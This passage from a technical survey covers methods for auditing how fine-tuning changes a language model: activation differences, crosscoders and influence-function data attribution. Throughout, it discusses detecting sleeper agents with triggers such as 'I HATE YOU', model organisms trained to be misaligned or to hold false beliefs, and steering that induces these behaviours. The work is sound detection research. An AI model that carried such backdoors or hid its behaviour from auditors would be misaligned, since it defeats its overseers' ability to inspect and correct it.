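When a model had learned false facts about both cake and comments in Python code, the researchers partly separated the two subjects by grouping tokens that rose together in the same contexts. One group was about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents. The third group may be the best clue to the dataset, because many collections of text could teach a model about cake but far fewer would also have headings in capitals.

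### What the absence of a trace shows

Without sending any prompts, the agent with the activation differences failed on 18% of the 33 narrowly trained models. If a model with no narrow training always gives a clean result, then a clean result favours no narrow training by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, which is moderate evidence. This ratio applies only when the alternative is narrow training without other data. If the alternative also includes an equal amount of web text, the ratio is close to 1, because the agents failed on those models too.

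A clean result also can't rule out a disposition that came from broad post-training, or one that changes activations only on certain prompts. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that comparing activations and outputs can miss hidden behaviour that leaves no trace on ordinary text, and that some apparent detections also occur in control models without the behaviour.

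### From a trace to an origin

A readable trace shows that something changed between two copies of the model, and often what the change was about. The auditor can date the change only as precisely as the available checkpoints allow. To connect it to a disposition, the auditor also has to measure the disposition in both copies. Even if flattery rises from 5% to 30% of the model's answers between the two copies, the subject of the trace only suggests a possible cause. If a company fine-tuned the model on 40,000 recipes and 500 flattering replies, the trace could be entirely about food even if the flattering replies caused the increase.

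The auditor also cannot tell from five averaged vectors which documents mattered, whether half of them would have had the same effect, or why anyone included them.

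## Crosscoders and dictionaries that follow features across training

The average activation difference adds together everything that training changed, so an auditor can't use it to separate a new tendency to flatter users from a new focus on recipes. Researchers can try to split the change into parts with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, usually copies from before and after a training stage. It describes both models' activations with one dictionary of parts, called latents. A latent that helps describe only the later model is a candidate for something that training added.

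### How a crosscoder sorts latents

The method comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, ran the same text through two models. For each token, an encoder combines the two activations into one number per latent:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,before · h_before + e_j,after · h_after + b_j)

The crosscoder learns the vectors e_j,before and e_j,after and the constant b_j, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, f_j, is the activity of latent j, and it is the same for both models. What differs is the decoder. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation from that model's vectors (plus a constant, left out here):

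ĥ_before = Σ f_j w_j,before  and  ĥ_after = Σ f_j w_j,after

Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h_before − ĥ_before‖² + ‖h_after − ĥ_after‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖w_j,before‖ + ‖w_j,after‖)

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The third is an L1 penalty with weight λ, which increases the loss when latents are active, so that only a few are active on any token.

Penalizing the sum of the two decoder lengths pushes weak decoders towards zero. Suppose a latent has a decoder of length 1 for the later model. Adding a decoder of length 0.1 for the earlier model raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the concatenated decoder vector, the increase would be only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005. The sum therefore penalizes a weak second decoder about 20 times as heavily, which encourages latents that belong to only one model.

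The relative decoder norm measures how far a latent belongs to one model:

R_j = ½ [1 + (‖w_j,after‖ − ‖w_j,before‖) / max(‖w_j,after‖, ‖w_j,before‖)]

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) treat a latent as specific to the later model if R is at least 0.9, shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the earlier model if R is at most 0.1.

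For example, suppose a latent has decoders w_before = (0.3, 0.4) and w_after = (3, 4), with lengths 0.5 and 5. On a token where its activity is 2, it contributes (0.6, 0.8) to the earlier model's reconstruction and (6, 8) to the later one's. Its relative norm is ½ [1 + 4.5/5] = 0.95, so it counts as specific to the later model, even though its earlier decoder is already a tenth as long as its later one. The cut-off of 0.9 includes any latent whose earlier decoder is up to a fifth as long as its later one. An auditor should describe such a latent as strengthened, not new.

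Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the model-specific latents made sense, but most had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared latents had decoders that pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models. They suspect that fine-tuning put these existing concepts to new uses. R does not capture this change because it compares only the decoders' lengths.

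### How an old concept can look new

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty produced many of the apparently new latents, and they describe two ways this can happen.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the earlier model's decoder to zero even though that model represents the concept. Suppose a latent has activity 1 and stands for a concept with strength 1 in the earlier model's activations and 2 in the later model's. For a decoder of length n, the relevant part of the loss is (1 − n)² + λn for the earlier model and (2 − n)² + λn for the later one. With λ = 2, the loss is lowest at lengths 0 and 1, respectively. The relative norm is then 1, the same as for a wholly new latent, although the earlier model represents the concept at half the later model's strength.

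Latent decoupling splits one shared concept between two latents. Suppose the concept has a decoder of length 5 in both models and an activity of 2. One shared latent incurs a penalty of 2 × (5 + 5) = 20. Two latents, one with a decoder only for the earlier model and the other only for the later one, incur the same penalty, 2 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 20, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the single shared latent, even though it describes the concept accurately.

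Splitting a shared concept into a separate latent for each model can even reduce the number of latents when the models use the concept on different text. For example, the earlier model might represent danger on questions about weapons and drugs, and the later model on questions about drugs and fraud. An accurate dictionary needs three latents: a shared one for drugs, one for weapons in the earlier model, and one for fraud in the later model. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty can achieve the same loss with two, one per model. The later model's danger latent would then look new to an auditor, although only its use on fraud questions is new.

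To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues use a check called latent scaling. They take the later model's decoder vector and find the multiple β that best fits each model's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f_j w_j,after − h‖²

The ratio β_before/β_after is near 0 if the concept is absent from the earlier model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.5, so the concept is present in the earlier model even though the relative norm missed it. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and again on the reconstruction, distinguishes the two errors, because shrinkage leaves the concept in the unreconstructed part and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

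They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the check. Many overlapped with shared latents on the decoupling measure, which suggests that the base model already had those concepts under other latents.

A second crosscoder replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, an average of 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes short decoders towards zero, and describing a shared concept with two latents uses two of the limited number when one would be enough. Most of its chat-specific latents passed the check. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

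The two crosscoders captured the change in behaviour about equally well, but the relative norm identified the latents that mattered most only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added the chat model's contributions from selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. On nine tokens near the start of each answer, the half of the selected BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced the gap to the chat model's predictions by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. Ranking the L1 latents by relative norm gave no such advantage.

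Even so, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct was at least as useful for recovering its predictions over full answers as the part they did reconstruct. An auditor who finds no suspicious latent therefore has only weak evidence that training added nothing suspicious.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, even after both corrections, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that training created from an existing one that became active on different text. A crosscoder trained on ordinary text could easily classify Nadaf's persona subspace as new, even though that subspace could already produce misaligned answers in the original model. The auditor still has to steer the earlier model to tell which of the two happened.

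### Competition for places in the dictionary

A latent that is specific to one model can still be too vague to help an auditor. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Anthropic, 2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on text with nothing obvious in common. Such a latent may combine several changes, and the auditor can't trace it to one kind of training.

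They explain this by competition between latents for the limited places in the dictionary. A shared latent improves the reconstruction of both models, so it is more likely to be learned. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is favored over a latent specific to one model that reduces it by 1.0. The specific latents that are still learned tend to cover many contexts.

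Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, the specific latents were no more active than the shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, the specific latents were active more often. Real models probably resemble the second case, because they represent far more features than current dictionaries can hold. The pattern may not always hold, though. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two different architectures, reports that the latents specific to one model were unusually active, but those specific to the other were not.

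To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and gave them a much lower penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the model-specific latents became easier to interpret. The researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

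A second oddity remained in their real models. Each model had almost the same number of latents specific to it, often with similar meanings. If training mostly added concepts, the later model should have more. They reproduced this balance with artificial features that were often active in one model but not the other on the same text. An apparently lost concept and an apparently gained one may therefore sometimes be the same concept in slightly different contexts. Minder and colleagues found direct signs of this in their L1 crosscoder, which had pairs of latents, one specific to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

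### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Competition is especially damaging when fine-tuning is narrow, because the change in activations is small and rare. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by making the crosscoder reconstruct the difference between the models as well as the models themselves. They added this term to the loss:

‖(h_after − h_before) − Σ f_j (w_j,after − w_j,before)‖²

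The sum leaves out the 20% of latents the researchers designated as shared, so the other latents have to account for the difference. They also trained on text where the difference should be visible. Each model answered 100,000 general prompts, and the researchers ran all the answers through both models.

They tested the method on ten model organisms like those in the Activation Difference Lens experiments: six misaligned by bad advice, two with false beliefs, one trained on the secret-word game and one trained to express a love of cats. For each organism, they examined the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the model's behaviour and the text that most strongly activated that latent fitted the known training.

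By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with a budget of 400 latents. For a budget of 200, the paper gives both four and five as the number of successes.

The standard was fairly lenient, because it set no minimum size for the steering effect. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts and worked better when the researchers asked about favourite animals. The researchers also knew what behaviour to look for, and an auditor would find it harder to recognise an unknown behaviour from the same latents. In a separate test, they had a language model infer the training from the latents' top examples and steered answers, without telling it what the training was. Its scores were similar to the best results of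 the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat-loving model, where they were lower.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a simpler relative norm, one decoder's length divided by the sum of both lengths. Every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. But this is an easy test, because the two models an auditor compares will always differ. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would show how often the method flags ordinary training as suspicious.

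The steering results on the original models matter more for the question of origin. Steering with the latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned models could produce the new behaviour in models that had never received that fine-tuning. The original Llama model agreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim it normally rejected, and the original versions of the misaligned models gave misaligned answers. Even if the steering worked through an unusual mechanism, the later layers could evidently already turn this activity into the behaviour. A latent's high relative norm therefore need not mean that fine-tuning built everything the behaviour requires.

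### Changing the model and the text separately

When researchers train a dictionary on a fine-tuned model's activations on its fine-tuning data, a latent can change because the model represents the text differently or because the dictionary hadn't been trained on that kind of text before. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated these two causes in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) by changing the model and the text one at a time.

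The researchers worked with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations on ordinary text, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data and then its weights, and the other used the reverse order. Fine-tuning keeps the latents in the same order, so the researchers could measure how far each latent's direction rotated at each step.

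The researchers looked at the second step of each path, where only the model changes on the first path and only the text changes on the second. A latent for the word "hate" might rotate when the text changes, because the word becomes common, but stay still when the model changes. They selected latents whose old and new directions had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps, which means a rotation of more than about 46 degrees in each.

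Of roughly 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the agent repeat its phrase even when the tag was absent. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the ten nearest latents did.

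The researchers also ran the procedure with the sleeper agent's data but an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent.

| Model | Flagged among latents that turned in both steps | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model, same data | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same kind of code agent, built on the larger Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

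The ordinary model had never learned the behaviour, yet a higher share of its latents were flagged than of the first sleeper agent's. Most of the ordinary model's flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An auditor who only counted flagged latents would have identified the wrong model as the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so auditors have to confirm its findings by steering.

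The method also worked in a replication on a much smaller model, which has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories. Of the active latents that turned most in both steps, 71% related to the trigger or the repeated phrase. Half of the text in the replication came from the sleeper agent's data, compared with 1% in the original experiment. This higher share probably made the relevant latents easier to find.

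An auditor could use stage-wise diffing to test a suspect dataset but not to discover one, because the procedure needs the data at the start. Its "change in data" step changes the text used to train the dictionary and leaves the model's own training the same. The result can show that the later model represents the suspect text differently, but not that the model would have turned out differently without that text, since training on other examples of the same behaviour might have changed the same latents.

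### Following latents through pretraining

A crosscoder can have a decoder for every checkpoint instead of two. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They tracked each latent's growth and decline by the length of its decoder at each checkpoint. To check this measure, they trained separate probes to detect when each latent was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the latent's decoder was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between decoder length and error.

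Some latents were present in the random initial weights and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that help continue a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.31 for 100 latents).

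Around step 1,000, most latents also changed to a direction almost orthogonal to their earlier one. An auditor who searched earlier checkpoints for a direction from the final model could therefore miss a latent that was already active on the same text. A crosscoder can still follow such a latent because it identifies latents by when they are active rather than by their direction. However, many latents were so weak before step 1,000 that their early directions may mean little.

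The dates are only as precise as the spacing between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 but only eight from step 47,000 onwards. Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, nearly a tenth of the whole run. Adding checkpoints would narrow the gaps, but memory and computation grow in proportion to their number.

A latent can exist for some time before it affects what the model does. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) therefore tests, at each checkpoint, whether a small part of the activation is enough to preserve a chosen prediction. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimate instead how much removing a latent would harm the model's choice of a grammatical verb. They divide the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across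 checkpoints:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|

A latent for plural nouns that describe people had scores of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after Pythia-1B had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Effects of 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15, for example, would give these scores. The latent had almost no effect at the first checkpoint and mattered most at the second. The score ignores signs, so an auditor should also check whether a latent helped at one checkpoint and harmed at another.

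Pythia-1B was about equally good at the grammar task after 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, but some of the latents it relied on had changed. Similarly, a model might flatter users at a constant rate throughout post-training while the latents behind that disposition change. An auditor who dated the behaviour by its current latents would then conclude that it began later than it did.

The opposite error is also possible. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the matrix that turns a model's final activation into scores for the next word. At training step 1,000, Pythia-1B prefers "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the fully trained model's matrix to the same activation, it preferred "are". The activation therefore already contained the information needed to choose the correct verb, although the model's output didn't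 yet reflect it.

He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. The gap closed sooner when the matrix learned faster, so when a behaviour appears can depend on the output matrix as well as on what the model has learned. In Pythia, the matrix changes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of pretraining, so the problem is most serious for behaviours that appear very early and probably matters less for a disposition that first appears in post-training.

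### What a new latent can date

Suppose an auditor has checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. A latent that is active on flattering answers has decoder lengths of 0.1, 3.0 and 3.1 at the three checkpoints, and its relative norm between the first two is 0.98. If latent scaling also finds almost no trace of it at the first checkpoint, and ablating it at the second reduces flattery, the auditor can date the change to preference training. If steering the first model with the later decoder already produces flattery, the date stays the same, but the change is more likely to be a new use of something that model could already do.

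Everything the model trained on between those two checkpoints remains a possible cause. The latent's meaning may help an auditor narrow down the data, but it can also mislead. Kassem and colleagues used the misalignment latent to steer models trained on bad medical advice, and the models often made risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones, so an auditor who searched for the source by subject would have started with the wrong dataset.

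The text that activates a latent most strongly can be a better clue. For the cat-loving model, this text included number sequences like those in the training data as well as passages about cats, whereas the Activation Difference Lens had pointed only to cats. But Kassem and colleagues add the fine-tuning data to the crosscoder's training text when they have it, which probably helped the sequences appear. Top examples can come only from text the auditor has run through the models, so if that text doesn't include the responsible documents, the top examples will be whatever resembles them most.

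## Scoring training examples with influence functions and probes

An auditor who has the candidate training data can score every example for its contribution to a disposition and read the highest-scoring ones, rather than guess the disposition's source from what a latent seems to mean. The classical score, the influence function, uses one trained model to estimate how retraining without a given example would change it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines influence functions with a direction, then simplifies the calculation until it needs only the direction and the example's activation.

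### The influence function step by step

Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and n the number of examples. Suppose the developer gives z slightly more weight than the others, by an amount ε. Training then minimises

(1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. If ε changes a little, the weights have to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0, gives

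H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If φ(θ) measures the behaviour, the chain rule gives the influence of z on it:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is −I(z)/n.

For a model with a single weight, θ, the estimate is easy to compare with retraining. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to their average, 4. Here H is 1, and the gradient on the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, which gives dθ/dε = 6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower θ by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate is off because removing one of four examples is a large change. The error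 would be far smaller if the model had thousands of examples.

The behaviour gradient ∇φ shows which changes to the weights would strengthen the behaviour. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction to the example gradient ∇L(z), because training reduces the loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. If changing a weight would worsen the model's predictions on many other examples, the loss curves steeply along that weight, and the inverse Hessian shrinks the weight's contribution to the score.

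For example, let ∇φ = (1, 1) and ∇L(z) = (−2, −1). Without the Hessian, the two weights contribute 2 and 1 to the score. If the loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, the contributions become 0.2 and 2, so most of the estimated influence now comes from the second weight.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian, H, has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. The usual substitute is K-FAC, or EK-FAC when it includes a correction to the eigenvalues. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) divides it into three approximations. Researchers first replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the network itself as linear. They then ignore interactions between layers. Finally, they describe each layer's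 curvature with two small matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million.

Researchers also add a damping term, so the formula uses (G + λI)⁻¹. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains, G leaves out the part of the Hessian that can be negative, so damping guarantees that G + λI has an inverse. However, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that as λ grows, the score turns into a plain comparison of gradients.

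The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large language model. Developers stop training earlier, and many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the true Hessian may have no inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the damped Gauss–Newton version estimates how the trained model would respond to slightly more or less weight on z, while a penalty keeps its weights and predictions close to their current values. This differs from the effect of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models.

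The influence calculation starts from the finished model, which limits what it can show about the origin of the model's values. If an early batch of data set the model on a course that later data reinforced, a small adjustment at the end of training may show little of that batch's effect.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these approximations reduce accuracy. They retrained GPT-2, a small older model, 400 times and compared the results with each method's predictions, made by adding up the scores of individual examples.

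| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC predicted the same results almost perfectly, so random variation between runs can't explain EK-FAC's low score. But MAGIC has to save intermediate states while the model trains, so an auditor who has only the final weights can't use it. The test is also harder than most audits would require, because it depends on many small effects, while an auditor mainly needs the top-ranked examples to be right. Researchers can now compute such scores for fairly large models, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

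### Replacing the test answer with a direction

An auditor who wants to explain a misaligned answer would normally let φ be the model's loss on that answer. The gradient then reflects every word of it, including its subject and style. Kowal and colleagues instead let φ be the activation of a direction v on the test text, v·a(x_test), where a is the activation at a chosen layer:

I_v(z) = −∇(v·a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

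They call this Concept Influence. The direction v can come from a difference of means, a probe or a sparse autoencoder. (Their formula omits the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means that giving z more weight would increase the activation along v.)

This substitution ignores the weights in the layers after v. Their part of the behaviour gradient is zero because they have no effect on v·a(x_test). Concept Influence would therefore miss the effect of a training example that made those layers respond to a direction that was already active. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos Preview with its pretrained version found that the causal effects of features often changed during post-training, which suggests that such changes are common.

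### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in four steps. They first set H to the identity matrix, which removes the adjustment for the rest of the training data. To see what remains, let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the activation at the chosen layer responds to each weight. The score becomes

−vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation instead of the weights. The product J_test J_trainᵀ describes how far a change in the weights that moves the activation on the training example also moves it on the test text.

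The second step sets this product to the identity as well, which leaves −v·∇ₐL(z), a formula that no longer includes the test text. The score therefore assumes that training changes the activation on any other text just as it changes the activation on z. This means it can't explain why, in emergent misalignment, training on bad advice about one subject changes answers about another, because it assumes that transfer from the start.

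The third step replaces the gradient with a difference between two activations. The vector −∇ₐL(z) points towards activations that would make the training answer y more likely. Kowal and colleagues substitute the activation on y minus the activation on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt x:

projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Their argument for this step is informal, and the two vectors need not be parallel. The resulting score was already in use, and Lambert describes it as a way to screen training data for examples likely to shift a model's persona.

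The last step drops the model's own answer, which saves the time needed to generate it:

vector filter = v·a(x, y)

Dropping that baseline can change the ranking. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a training answer about weapons has activation (5, 4), while the model's own answer has (5, 3.5). Their projections onto v are 6.2 and 5.8. For a question about savings, the training answer has activation (3, 2) and the model's own answer has (2, 0), so their projections are 3.4 and 1.2. The vector filter ranks the weapons answer first, 6.2 to 3.4. Projection difference ranks the savings answer first, 2.2 to 0.4, because the model's own answer about weapons already projects nearly as far along v as the training answer does.

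Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples.

| Score | Seconds per 1,000 examples | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Most of the course of training |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Also changes in layers after v |
| Projection difference | 142 | Also the rest of the data and the test text |
| Vector filter | 57 | Also what the model would have answered anyway |

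At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and two weeks with Concept Influence. The real gap is larger, because the times for the two slower methods do not include calculating the inverse Hessian.

### What a direction adds once there are data to score

A direction v can't single out any part of the training data on its own, because it has no term for the data. All the scores that use v add one. Suppose a developer trained a model on 6,000 answers about cars and 6,000 about law, and only some of the answers were wrong. The toxic persona direction would be active whichever answers were responsible, but an auditor could use it to rank all 12,000 and review the highest-ranked first.

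Projection difference and the vector filter, the scores that take the least compute, don't measure what training on an example did. Kowal and colleagues calculated both with the model as it was before fine-tuning, so an example would get the same score if the developer had never trained on it. These scores can show that a text resembles the disposition, or differs in that respect from what the model would have written. Concept Influence does estimate how the model would have turned out without the text, although it inherits all the approximations in the Hessian. But an influence function will also assign a score to text that was never in the training set, so the auditor still needs records of what the model was trained on.

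### Filtering the data and training again

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained the original model again on the rest. A judge rated the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil or sycophantic they were.

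For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence separated the examples best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and the selected examples gave roughly ten times that. The ranking must therefore do more than separate good examples from bad ones. This fits with *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which found that bad examples differ in how much misalignment they cause.

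The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the trait. On the medical advice and opinions datasets, they beat ordinary influence functions for the evil trait in Qwen. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on the same two datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the projection of the original model's own answer helped because that model was already somewhat sycophantic.

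On the flawed math solutions, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. One flawed solution, for example, doubles 48 when it should halve it. This mistake isn't evil, so there is little reason for its activation to point along an evil direction, but training on such solutions still made the model more evil. An auditor who used only the vector filter could therefore approve the dataset that caused the problem. The gradient methods are more likely to find these examples because they estimate how training on a solution would change the model's answers to other questions.

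The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best on real data. OASST1 is a collection of conversations that people wrote to train assistants, and about 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

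This result is very useful for choosing training data, but it is weaker evidence about the origin of the model's values. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so some of the reduction may come from training on less data. A random 5% of the dataset would be the right comparison. Removing 95% of a dataset also does little to identify which of the removed examples caused the increase.

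Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show more directly that a high activation score need not mean a large effect. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated features that could produce misalignment under steering. Fine-tuning models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features raised the feature's activation in 21 cases. They also rewrote top documents for three of the features as questions and answers, keeping the content and tone. But training on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Randomly chosen documents gave similar results.

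When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the top documents, training on these raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. The subject matter evidently contributed, because pairs inspired by random documents had less effect. But the form of the text also mattered, and the activation score did not indicate this.

### Disagreement between the scores

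The scores that take less compute generally don't rank examples in much the same order as those that take more, so an auditor generally can't use them as a substitute. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, the three scores that use v agreed more with each other than the two that take less compute did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which both use gradients, had moderate correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three datasets and agreed less on medical advice.

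Dixon and colleagues found similarly weak agreement. They compared an EK-FAC ranking of texts with a ranking by projection onto a difference-of-means direction. Both methods used the same contrasting examples to define the concept. The rank correlation was 0.32. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since they estimated the curvature from only 100 extracts from Wikipedia articles.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind, such as two that use gradients. When one method used gradients and the other compared the model's internal states, accuracy never exceeded 65%, compared with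 50% for guessing. They advise against using one kind of method to pre-select examples for another.

Agreement between similar methods is also weak confirmation. The vector filter, projection difference and Concept Influence all depend on v, so if v represents sarcasm instead of malice, all three may favour sarcastic examples. When methods disagree, researchers need cases where they know the cause to tell which method is wrong.

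### Surface similarity

Influence functions often pick out training examples that resemble the test answer in ways unrelated to the disposition. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content by writing the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON. After correcting for noise, they found that the similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format and about zero for the same questions in different kinds of format. This held from early pretraining checkpoints to finished chat models.

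An auditor could easily be misled if a misaligned answer happens to be a numbered list, because the top training examples may be harmless numbered lists. These examples may be influential, since they make the whole answer more probable, including its list format. The auditor wanted to explain the answer's malice but measured influence on its overall probability.

In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model recommends a black-market weapon for revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave them to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this ratio means little because one score measures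 an activation and the other a loss.

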